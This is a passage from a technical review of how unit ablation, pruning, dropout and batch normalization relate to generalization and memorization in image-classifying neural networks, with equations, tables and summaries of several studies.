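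They also tested prunability on double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider. Measures that only grow with network size can't predict this pattern. Among convolutional networks of 32 widths trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation with test loss was 0.36 for prunability, 0.14 for robustness to random weight changes and 0.13 for margins. For test error, the share of wrong answers, the correlation was 0.13 for prunability and 0.43 for margins. In a second set of networks, all ResNet-18s, prunability had correlations of 0.48 with test loss and 0.76 with test error, only slightly higher than the 0.45 and 0.74 for robustness to random weight changes.

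### Removing weights and silencing units

A weight carries the activation of one unit to one unit in the next layer, so silencing a unit has the same effect as deleting all its outgoing weights. Two fully connected layers of 512 units have 262,144 weights between them. Silencing one unit in the first layer removes 512 of these weights, all carrying the same signal. Deleting 512 weights at random instead removes about one of each receiving unit's 512 inputs. The lost inputs usually come from different units, so every signal still reaches most of the next layer.

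The two measures also cover different parts of the damage. Prunability marks the point where removing the weights that seem least important starts to raise the training loss, while the ablation area covers the whole decline to chance accuracy under random removal. A network could have many negligible weights and still depend heavily on each of its units. The results of Kuhn and colleagues therefore support a general link between robustness to removal and generalization, but they don't test the ablation area.

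### Flat minima

Both measures resemble an older idea, that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat minimum. The training loss is a function of all the weights, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it. If u is a random change with variance σ² in each weight, the average rise at a minimum is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+u)] - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

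where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H) is the sum of its curvatures. Morcos and colleagues argue that their findings fit this picture, because disturbing a single direction should have little effect on a network in a flat minimum. However, silencing a unit means moving all its outgoing weights to zero, which can be a long way, and flatness only describes the immediate surroundings.

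Kuhn and colleagues compared pruning with random changes of the same size to the same weights. Pruning generally raised the training loss more. It sometimes lowered the test loss in a ResNet-18, which random changes did not, but it did not do so in a smaller convolutional network. Robustness to pruning therefore depends on more than flatness.

One objection to this idea is that sharp minima can generalize too, a result that Morcos and colleagues credit to Laurent Dinh and co-workers. Zhang and Louis (2025) point out in *Position* that raw sharpness depends on which weights are used to express the network's function. For example, if a ReLU unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v should output 1 for an input of 1, the squared-error loss is (uv − 1)². The weights u = v = 1 and the weights u = 100, v = 0.01 give the same function, but the curvature along v, which is 2u², is 2 in the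 first case and 20,000 in the second.

This kind of rescaling does not affect the ablation area, because silencing the unit removes the same contribution in both cases. It also does not affect the 2018 noise test, in which Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's variability. It does affect pruning by size, because in the second case v is one of the first weights removed, and removing it disables the unit.

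Zhang and Louis show that measures based on the size of weights can be very unstable. For a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing, lowering the learning rate of the optimizer Adam from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one such measure, the path norm, from about 0.1 to 100,000 or more for small training sets, while test error hardly changed. They want anyone who proposes a measure to check whether it stays stable under such changes, whether it reflects the difficulty of the data, and whether it keeps drifting after training accuracy reaches 100%.

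Flatness is still a competitive predictor. Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, compared 27 existing measures with a new one based on how weights change during training. A flatness measure based on adding random noise to the weights had Kendall correlations with the generalization gap of 0.61 on CIFAR-10, 0.55 on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 0.55 on MNIST. The new measure's correlations were 0.68, 0.67 and 0.55. A variant of the flatness measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight had a correlation of only 0.15 on CIFAR-10. Kuhn and colleagues used this kind of scaling when they compared flatness with prunability, so they may have understated how well flatness performs relative to prunability.

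### Noise stability and the 2020 competition

Noise stability is a related property. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes it as how little a network reacts to random changes in its parameters, and *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) uses stability on the training data to derive a bound for the original network, where earlier bounds covered only noisy or compressed versions. One can also add the noise to activations, as Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) did in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*. They add random noise to a layer's activations a, with an average energy of ν times that of a, and measure the change in the next layer's input z:

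$$\beta = \frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\lVert z' - z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

A low β means high noise stability. Ignoring the bias terms, the expected value of β is the layer's average squared amplification over all directions, divided by its squared amplification of the signal. If the outgoing weights of a 100-unit layer pass on one direction and block the other 99, β is 0.01 for a signal in that direction. The layer is then very stable, but removing that direction would erase everything the layer passes on. Noise stability and low reliance on single directions are therefore different properties.

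Morwani and colleagues entered this measure in a contest that Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted code that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number, which should be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. All the networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training accuracy did not help predict the gap. Entries were scored on how much information the order of two networks by this number gives about the order of their gaps, among networks that share certain hyperparameters. This guards against the kind of confounding that learning rate caused in the 2018 experiments.

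Morwani and colleagues' noise stability measure came fifth, with an average score of 6.51 on the four final tasks and only 0.67 on one of them. If 100 is perfect prediction and errors are equally likely in both directions, a score of 6.5 corresponds to ordering about 65% of pairs correctly. Their method was similar to the noise test of Morcos and colleagues, but they scaled the noise to the whole layer and did not measure accuracy.

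*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry. Natekar and Sharma blended pairs of training images from the same class in equal parts and measured how often the network misclassified the blend. They multiplied this error rate by a measure of how poorly the classes separate inside the network. The product scored between 9.24 and 43.99 on the final tasks, and 0.00 on a set of CIFAR-10 networks released for practice.

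The closest relative of the ablation curve came after the contest. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, plotted training accuracy against the strength of such blending, from none to half and half. With A(t) as the accuracy at strength t, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their main score works out to

$$G = 2\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\big(1-A(t)\big)\,dt$$

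The factor 1 − t gives most weight to accuracy lost under mild blending, whereas the ablation area weights every stage of removal equally. On the contest's 550 networks, G averaged 21.41, very close to the winner's 21.43. Accuracy at half-and-half blending alone averaged 17.48, so the whole curve added information. Combining the two gave 23.62.

Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise and found it less predictive than blending. When they blended activations after the first layer instead of the images, the average fell from 21.41 to 8.29. When they blended across classes, the same change lowered the average from 18.49 to 11.49, although blending inside the network worked clearly better on two of the eight tasks. Disturbances inside a network thus seem to predict test performance less dependably than disturbances of its input, so the ablation area may be less dependable too. The contest's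 networks are public, so researchers can score the area on them directly.

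## What dropout and batch normalization change

Dropout accounted for most of prunability's success in predicting generalization in the networks that Kuhn and colleagues compared. Dropout turns off random units during training, much as an ablation experiment does afterwards, so it is the obvious candidate for making a network rely less on single directions. Morcos and colleagues found that it protects memorizing networks against ablation only up to about the dropout rate used in training. Batch normalization seemed to give broader protection, although its purpose is quite different.

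### Dropout at three rates

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true or fully random labels. The hidden layers each had 2,048 units, four times as many as in the main experiment, and training lasted 5,000 epochs instead of 640. Networks with random labels took longer to converge, and their final fit was worse at higher dropout rates. *To grok or not to grok* (2023), a study of networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, reports a more extreme case. Three-layer networks with a dropout rate of only 0.05 failed to memorize the training set when it covered more than 30% of the possible examples and at least 10% of its answers were wrong.

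When Morcos and colleagues removed units at random, networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels both kept nearly all their training accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that point, the accuracy of the random-label networks began to fall much faster than that of the true-label networks. The three true-label networks were about equally robust despite their different dropout rates.

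### The copying argument

Morcos and colleagues had expected this. A memorizing network with spare capacity can withstand dropout by copying the information in one direction to several others. Training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires, so removing a larger share of the units after training removes every copy of some of the information.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose a network needs 20 separate items of information to classify an image, and holds each item in k units. Removing a random fraction f of the units destroys all the copies of a given item with probability of about f^k. The chance that all 20 items survive is therefore

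$$P = (1 - f^k)^{20}$$

| Copies of each item (k) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

To keep the chance of survival above 80%, a network needs two copies at a dropout rate of 0.1, three at 0.2 and four at 0.3. With four copies, the chance is still 0.85 when 30% of the units are missing, but only 0.06 when 60% are. In each row, the chance stays high up to the dropout rate that the number of copies was chosen for, then falls steeply, like the curves for random labels.

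The example also suggests why networks trained on true labels might behave differently. If a network needs only five items to classify an image instead of 20, four copies of each give it a 50% chance of still being able to classify the image after losing 60% of its units. A network that has learned a general rule may well need fewer items per image, and it uses the same items for thousands of images. Morcos and colleagues don't explain why the three true-label curves are similar.

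Their experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the networks made copies. Narrower margins could also explain the result, as they could for the networks trained without dropout, and dropout made random labels even harder to fit.

Dropout also changes the ablation test. It often sets units to zero during training, so ablating units to zero puts the network in a state fairly similar to those it was trained in. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation in fully connected ReLU networks. In networks trained with dropout on MNIST and on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), zero did less damage, especially in the second hidden layer. In networks trained with weight decay instead, the average sometimes did less damage. A comparison between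 networks with and without dropout therefore partly measures how well they have adapted to zeroed units. This doesn't affect the comparison between true and random labels, since both kinds of network had dropout.

### Looking for the copies

Later studies examined redundancy more directly. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) divides the information in a layer into three kinds. Redundant information is available from any of several units, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several units together. Amjad and colleagues give an example of synergy in which the class depends on whether the outputs of two on-off units differ, and neither output alone provides any information about the class. Losing either unit then destroys the information completely.

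When dropout removes a unit, the network can lose information that only that unit carries (unique information) or that can only be read from it together with other units (synergistic information). Redundant information survives in the remaining units. In small networks trained on logic-gate tasks, dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers and reduced reliance on individual neurons, as predicted by the argument that networks withstand dropout by copying information across units.

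*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) found that networks trained with dropout had many units whose incoming weights pointed in nearly the same direction. When a two-layer network was trained with dropout to fit a target function that a single hidden unit could compute, the incoming weights of all its units pointed in just two directions. Without dropout, they didn't cluster like this. For larger networks, the study counted how many directions were needed for every unit's incoming weights to lie within about 18 degrees of one of them (a cosine similarity above 0.95). Dropout also lowered this count, relative to the number of units, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

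Removing units in pairs is another way to detect redundancy. If two units encode the same information, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such pairs in a small network trained on MNIST. However, units that aren't exact copies can show the same pattern. If two units both contribute to a large margin between the correct class's score and the others, the network may still classify correctly after losing either one but not after losing both.

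All this evidence comes from networks that learned real structure, but the copying argument is mainly about memorized labels. Counting near-copies in random-label networks at several dropout rates would test it directly. Training with missing units can also have outcomes other than copies. For example, a later variant called example-tied dropout steers memorized examples into chosen units that an experimenter can then discard.

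### How far true-label networks hold out

In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) varied the dropout rate during training independently of the share of units silenced at test time. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers on 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST images with their true labels. For each setting, they averaged results over 20 training runs and 100 random selections of silenced units per network.

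They looked at how the test loss L changes with the number of training images N, which roughly follows a power law:

$$L \propto N^{\alpha}$$

A negative α means that more data improves the network. With a training dropout rate of 0.1, α stayed negative until about 60% of the units were missing at test time. Beyond that point α was positive, so networks trained on more data did worse. These networks tolerated about six times their training dropout rate, far more than the random-label networks of 2018 did.

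Raising the dropout rate during training moved this boundary only a little. With a dropout rate of about 0.25 in training, the networks could lose 70% of their units before more data began to hurt. This fits the 2018 finding that dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference with true labels. When the dropout rate in training was above about 0.7, the networks no longer learned effectively.

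The boundary concerns the test loss, which depends on a network's confidence as well as whether its answer is right. Accuracy declined too gradually for Pan and colleagues to find a clear breaking point. They also trained no networks on random labels, so their results support only the part of the comparison about networks trained on true labels.

### Batch normalization in the CIFAR-10 networks

Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and four without it, then removed feature maps from each network in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust to the removals.

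Batch normalization doesn't make memorizing networks as robust as generalizing ones. Morcos and colleagues used it in all their convolutional networks unless they stated otherwise, including the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in their central experiment. In that experiment, networks trained on corrupted labels still lost accuracy faster.

In networks trained without batch normalization, a large share of the individual feature maps had a high class selectivity index. Batch normalization substantially lowered selectivity but increased the mutual information between a feature map and the class. These results are compatible because a less selective feature map can carry more information about the class than a more selective one.

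Batch normalization could produce this combination simply by shifting units' activations. Take an invented unit whose input before the ReLU is the same for every image of a class, and let the ten classes give it the values 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and so on down to −4.5. These average zero, as they would after batch normalization with no learned shift. The ReLU passes on 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for five of the classes and 0 for the others. The class selectivity index is

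$$\frac{4.5 - 8/9}{4.5 + 8/9} \approx 0.67$$

and the unit's output gives about 2.2 bits of information about the class. Now lower every input by 4. Only the first class still gets through, with an output of 0.5. The index rises to 1 and the information falls to 0.47 bits.

Without batch normalization, a unit's average input can drift down during training until only one class activates it. Batch normalization keeps resetting the average. The network can still produce such a unit by learning a negative shift, but the shift usually starts at zero. The rescaling step doesn't change a single unit's index, because a positive factor applied to all its outputs cancels out of the fraction.

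Morcos and colleagues note that the networks without batch normalization contained some dead feature maps, and that these have a selectivity index of 0. Dead maps also carry no information, so they lower both average selectivity and average mutual information in those networks. This makes the difference in selectivity between networks with and without batch normalization look smaller than it is among live maps, and the difference in mutual information look larger. Dead maps may also affect the ablation curve. Removing 30% of the units at random removes about 30% of the live ones in either kind of network, but a network with many dead units has to spread its information over fewer live ones.

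Amjad and colleagues confirmed the gain in robustness in fully connected networks but not the fall in selectivity. They trained 50 networks for each setting on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, and 35 on CIFAR-10. Those with both batch normalization and dropout seemed more robust to random removal than those with other forms of regularization. Their selectivity measure was the Kullback–Leibler selectivity,

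$$\max_c \; D_{KL}\big(P(A \mid C = c)\,\big\Vert\,P(A)\big)$$

which is the distance between a unit's distribution of outputs for its most distinctive class and its distribution over all images. With batch normalization, this measure and the mutual information were both higher than in the other networks.

Part of the disagreement may come from how selectivity was measured. A unit that is silent only for cats has a class selectivity index close to zero, but its Kullback–Leibler selectivity is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the same as for a unit that responds only to cats. Amjad and colleagues also found more active units in the deeper layers of their CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization, and activating dead units raises the average of any such measure. The studies also differed in architecture and in the dropout they added.

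Morcos and colleagues propose that batch normalization reduces reliance on single directions partly by lowering selectivity. Results from Amjad and colleagues make that less convincing, since their networks became more robust while becoming more selective by at least one reasonable measure. Amjad and colleagues suggest that combining batch normalization with dropout makes deeper layers more redundant. In line with this, removing the most informative units from these networks had about the same effect as removing the least informative ones.

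### Other effects of batch normalization

Adding batch normalization also changes how a network trains. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argue in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that its main benefit is allowing larger learning rates, which lead to faster convergence and better generalization. Without it, large updates can make the loss diverge, and activations can grow uncontrollably from layer to layer. Learning rate had already confounded the comparison of 200 networks, and it could confound this one too, since Morcos and colleagues don't list the learning rates for the networks with and without batch normalization.

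Giving both groups the same learning rate wouldn't fully solve the problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, analysed a one-layer network and found that batch normalization changes the effective learning rate from η to

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{L^2}$$

where γ is the learned scale and L measures the length of the weight vector. If the weights double in length, the effective rate falls to a quarter.

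Networks with and without batch normalization also differ in how fast they converge. If those with batch normalization fitted their labels earlier, they had more of the 100 epochs left to increase the correct answer's score relative to the others.

Making all the activations in a layer ten times larger and the outgoing weights ten times smaller leaves the ablation curve unchanged, but the curve does depend on whether some units contribute much more than others. Suppose ten units together give the correct class a lead of 10. If each contributes 1, removing any of them reduces the lead by a tenth. If one contributes 5.5 and the others 0.5 each, removing a random unit still reduces the lead by 1 on average, but one time in ten it removes more than half the lead. Batch normalization gives every unit the same spread before applying the learned scale, which could make contributions more even. Unlike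 a wider lead from longer training, this would be a real reduction in reliance on single units.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a network with batch normalization until it converged, then folded the normalization into its weights and continued training without it. The training loss fell further while the validation loss rose. Measuring ablation curves just before and after this second stage would give a cleaner comparison because the two networks started from the same function, although the second would have trained for longer.

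### Mini-batch noise as a regularizer

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why batch normalization might reduce reliance on single units. During training, each image appears in a different mini-batch every time, so the mean and standard deviation used to normalize it vary at random. With M images in a batch, the random error in the mean has a standard deviation 1/√M times the unit's own, or about 18% for a batch of 32, 9% for 128 and 3% for 1,024.

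On average, this noise has nearly the same effect as normalizing with fixed statistics and adding a penalty ζγ² to the loss, where

$$\zeta = \frac{\rho + 2}{8M}\,I(\gamma) + \frac{1}{2M}\,\overline{s(\bar h)}$$

The first term comes from noise in the standard deviation. In it, ρ measures how heavy the tails of the unit's distribution are, and I(γ) is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to γ. Across several units, this term penalizes correlations between them. The second term comes from noise in the mean. In it, h̄ is the unit's normalized activation, s is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as h̄ increases, and the bar denotes the average over the training images. This term penalizes units with larger outputs more, which pushes units towards equal strength.

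That penalty should discourage copying, because two copies of a unit are perfectly correlated. If the theory is right, batch normalization makes networks robust mainly by evening out the units' contributions, whereas dropout does so by duplicating units. The redundancy that Amjad and colleagues suspected could then come from the dropout in their networks. But the derivation assumes that the units in a layer are independent, and it starts from a one-layer network. Luo and colleagues' extension to deep networks is only approximate.

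Both terms are proportional to 1/M, so the regularizing effect should be weaker with larger batches. Luo and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 images lowered accuracy and led to overfitting, and adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each block of layers brought a large improvement.

They cite the 2018 ablation result as support for their theory but did no unit ablations of their own. A direct test would check whether the benefit of batch normalization for the ablation area disappears as batches grow. Morcos and colleagues varied batch size in their sweep of 96 training settings, so they had some of the necessary data, but they compared the area only with test accuracy.

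### Both techniques in AlexNet

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested dropout and batch normalization on a larger task. They trained AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, on 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. The baseline had dropout only in its fully connected layers. One variant added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers, and another added dropout to the fifth, setting a random half of its feature maps to zero at each training step.

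Zhou and colleagues removed one unit at a time and recorded the max class accuracy drop, the largest fall in accuracy on any single class. A large value means some class depends heavily on that unit. Batch normalization lowered the values in all the convolutional layers and left overall accuracy about the same. Dropout lowered them much more for all units in the fifth layer, but reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points.

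Dropout also raised the values in the fourth layer, which had no dropout. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. Protecting one layer may therefore shift some of the dependence to another, so anyone who ablates only the protected layer would overestimate the gain in robustness.

The large effect of dropout here is consistent with its limited effect in the MNIST experiment. Removing one unit takes away far less than the 50% of the layer that was missing during training. The copying argument predicts that dropout protects the network when the fraction removed is well below the training rate. Zhou and colleagues tested only that range, so their results don't show what would happen if this network lost 70% of the layer.

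Spreading information across units made them harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people had labelled with 1,198 visual concepts, such as objects and textures. They counted a unit as interpretable if its regions matched a concept closely enough. Dropout greatly reduced the number of interpretable units in the fifth layer, and units also became less important to any one class.

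### Normalization and memorization

Batch normalization usually improves generalization, but Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) found in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* that it also increases memorization. They trained five convolutional architectures, from the small LeNet to ResNet-50, on four image datasets in which some labels were wrong. Networks with batch normalization fitted the wrong labels better than those without it, in every dataset and at every share of wrong labels. These networks also fitted the wrong labels faster in the tests that tracked the loss during training. The difference remained when Doan and colleagues compared networks at the same number of training steps or the same test loss, so faster convergence alone doesn't explain it.

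Batch normalization made the networks leak more about their training data. Doan and colleagues used an attack that predicts whether a given image was in the training set. On CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, the attack's success score was about 5 percentage points higher against networks with batch normalization than against networks without it.

Their explanation concerns outliers, images to which a unit responds very differently from the rest of the batch. In a simplified model, they calculated how much one training step increases the network's lead for an outlier's given label. Batch normalization multiplies this increase by approximately

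$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 \left(1 - \frac{1 + t^2}{B}\right)^2$$

where σ is the unit's standard deviation over the batch, t is the outlier's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations, and B is the batch size. For an outlier five standard deviations from the mean in a batch of 256, the second factor is about 0.81. If γ is twice σ, the network learns the outlier's label about 3.2 times as fast at that step.

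The process can reinforce itself. An outlier that the network still gets wrong pushes γ up, while σ depends mostly on the ordinary images and hardly changes. The ratio γ/σ therefore grows, and the next step has a larger effect. Doan and colleagues found support for this account by adding a penalty on the ratio to the training loss. Memorization of wrong labels fell from 100% to mostly 0%, while accuracy on the correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%.

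In *To grok or not to grok*, however, the learned scales had the reverse effect. Batch normalization reduced the influence of units that memorized wrong answers in favour of units that had learned the arithmetic rule. Networks with batch normalization were also more likely to give the right answer to training examples whose labels were wrong. One possible explanation for the different results, which neither study tested, is that one exact rule covers every correct example in arithmetic, whereas photographs contain many unusual cases that a network has to learn one by one.

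Memorization and reliance on single directions may not always rise together. Batch normalization increased memorization of wrong labels in the networks of Doan and colleagues, but it reduced reliance on single units in the 2018 ablation experiments of Morcos and colleagues. However, the two studies used different networks, and Doan and colleagues removed no units. Ablating networks trained on the same partly wrong labels, with and without batch normalization, would show whether both effects occur at once.

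Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which computes a mean and standard deviation for each input across all the units in a layer. Doan and colleagues extended their tests of memorization to an image transformer with layer normalization, but again removed no units. *To grok or not to grok* found no sign that layer normalization weakens memorizing units the way batch normalization does. No one appears to have repeated the 2018 ablation comparison for layer normalization.

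The result for batch normalization may not carry over to layer normalization, which uses no batch statistics and so doesn't add the noise that Luo and colleagues identify as the source of regularization. Layer normalization also does less to even out how much the units vary. If one unit varies ten times as much as another, batch normalization gives both the same spread, while layer normalization divides both by the same number and preserves the ratio.

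Ablation would also work differently with layer normalization, which recalculates its statistics for every input, whereas batch normalization uses fixed statistics at test time. If an experimenter silences half the units just before a layer normalization step, the step rescales the remaining units and can partly make up for the weaker signal. The ablation curve would then depend on this correction as well as on how widely the network had spread its information.

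## Removing class-selective units from trained networks

A unit with a high class selectivity index responds mainly to one class, which suggests that the network uses it to recognize that class. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing units one at a time and comparing each unit's index with the damage this caused. The index predicted the damage poorly, and they suggested that highly selective units might be harmful. Later studies reproduced much of this but disputed the conclusion. Selective units look more important when one measures the damage to each class separately, or compares units only with others in the same layer.

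### Selectivity and damage in the 2018 networks

Morcos and colleagues used the same three network designs as in their other ablation experiments, except that the MNIST network had only 128 units in each hidden layer. All the networks had learned true labels, so they could measure the damage from removing a unit as the rise in test loss. A positive correlation between a unit's selectivity index and this damage would mean selective units matter more.

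On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units made hardly any difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective feature maps tended to do more damage. In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective feature maps were no more important than the others. Using mutual information instead of the class selectivity index gave similar results.

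Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, and in all three networks removing units from early layers did more damage than removing units from late ones. Pooling the layers would therefore give a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer, early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship.

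A likely reason is that the most useful early features help with every class. A feature map that detects vertical edges responds to trucks, cats and ships, so its class selectivity index is low, but many later units depend on it. Jumpei Ukita's *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018) supports this explanation. As Amjad and colleagues summarize it, removing filters tuned to a particular orientation from early layers harmed classification more than removing untuned filters. So a unit can be selective for a feature and important without being selective for a class. Morcos and colleagues had warned that their result might not extend to selectivity for features.

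The index also ignores how strongly a unit responds. Suppose one unit's output averages 0.1 for cats and 0 for everything else, while another's averages 5 for cats and 3 for everything else. Their indices are 1 and 0.25, but the gap between cats and other classes is 2 for the second unit, twenty times the gap for the first. If their outgoing weights are similar, the second unit has far more influence on the network's answer.

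Unlike the class selectivity index, measures based on weights can predict which units are more important. Research on pruning had found that the L1 norm of a filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, predicts the damage from removing it. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between this norm and selectivity in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that, in a small MNIST network, removing the units whose incoming weights had changed most during training generally did the most damage.

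These results don't show that selectivity is harmful, because a unit that can be removed without effect is only unnecessary. Leavitt and Morcos later tested for harm by changing selectivity during training. The closest test in an already trained network is to look for selective units whose removal improves performance.

### Units whose removal lowers the loss

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found such units in versions of AlexNet and VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time from the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. They measured selectivity with nearly the same index that Morcos and colleagues used, and measured damage as the percentage rise in the loss.

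| Network and layer | Correlation of selectivity with damage | Median rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 | 0.053% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 | 0.064% |
| VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 | 0.023% |
| VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 | 0.030% |

Removing a unit typically did a little damage, and removing less selective units tended to do more. For example, removing one fc6 unit in AlexNet with a selectivity index of 0.71 raised the loss by 0.29%, while removing another with an index of 0.96 lowered it by 0.05%. Selectivity and damage were also negatively correlated in nearly all the convolutional layers. Morcos and colleagues had found this pattern only in early layers, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain why it extended to late layers here.

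Deleting selective units improved performance for only a minority of them, although the paper's full title states the improvement without that limit. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, 597 of the 2,048 units with an above-median selectivity index (about 29%) lowered the loss when removed.

Removing these 597 units typically raised the loss for the category each responded to most and lowered it for the others. Each category supplied only one test image in a thousand, so a unit's large benefit to one category could be outweighed by slight harm to the other 999.

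Kanda and colleagues may have overestimated the harm done by class-selective units, because they used only the five validation images per category on which the networks performed best. When a network already classifies an image confidently, another unit supporting the right category helps little, but units tuned to other categories can still interfere. Repeating the measurement on all 50,000 validation images would show whether removing selective units still lowers the loss as often.

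Kanda and colleagues then removed many units from a layer at once, varying the proportion of selective and non-selective ones. Accuracy was highest with a mixture of both. They counted a unit as non-selective if its selectivity index was below the median, which was about 0.9 in both AlexNet layers, so many of the "non-selective" units still had strong preferences. The result supports keeping a variety of units and is hard to reconcile with the idea that selective units are harmful in general.

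### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a unit can matter a great deal to a few classes and hardly affect overall accuracy. If a test set has C classes of equal size, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes for each class:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c$$

Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, these two losses lower overall accuracy by 0.06 and 0.04 points, about half of the total fall.

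Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered accuracy on the fountain and hot spring classes. For more than half the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched what the removed unit responded to.

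A drop in one class's accuracy changes overall accuracy more when there are fewer classes. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 23-point drop in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Averaging therefore explains the 2018 result for ImageNet better than the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Zhou and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a negative number. Their negative correlation between class selectivity and the max class accuracy drop therefore means that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Their positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop means that removing more selective units did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. The L1 norm predicted both kinds of damage.

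A simple classifier was trained to predict which class would be harmed most by removing each unit. It learned from units in three networks and was tested on units in two others that had started from different random weights. Using each unit's selectivity for each class, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among the 365 classes. It did about as well (39%) using how closely each unit matched each labelled visual concept.

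To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues greedily removed whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy the most at each step, and repeated this for every class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect. Some of this difference arises because choosing the most damaging unit at each step also favours units whose measured damage is high by chance. But a 40-point drop after ten removals is far larger than chance is likely to produce.

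### Chance and the largest drop

The max class accuracy drop is the largest of hundreds of noisy measurements, so it would be above zero even if units had no special relation to any class. A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose removing a unit turns a fraction r of right answers wrong and the same fraction of wrong answers right, where both are shares of all images and fall on classes at random. With n test images per class, the measured change for one class has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

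$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{n}}$$

Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation images per class for places and 50 for ImageNet. With r = 0.02, the model gives:

| Dataset | Classes | Standard deviation for one class | Expected largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 365 | 1.4 points | about 4 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.8 points | about 10 points |

A 10-point drop in some ImageNet class could therefore be due to chance. On places, the largest drop due to chance would typically reach 10 points only if removing one unit changed the network's success on nearly a quarter of all images. The drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be due to chance. Chance also doesn't explain why the worst-hit class was successfully predicted from what the unit responds to, since a class picked out by chance would be hard to predict this way.

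Zhou and colleagues ran a control that deals with part of the problem. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back:

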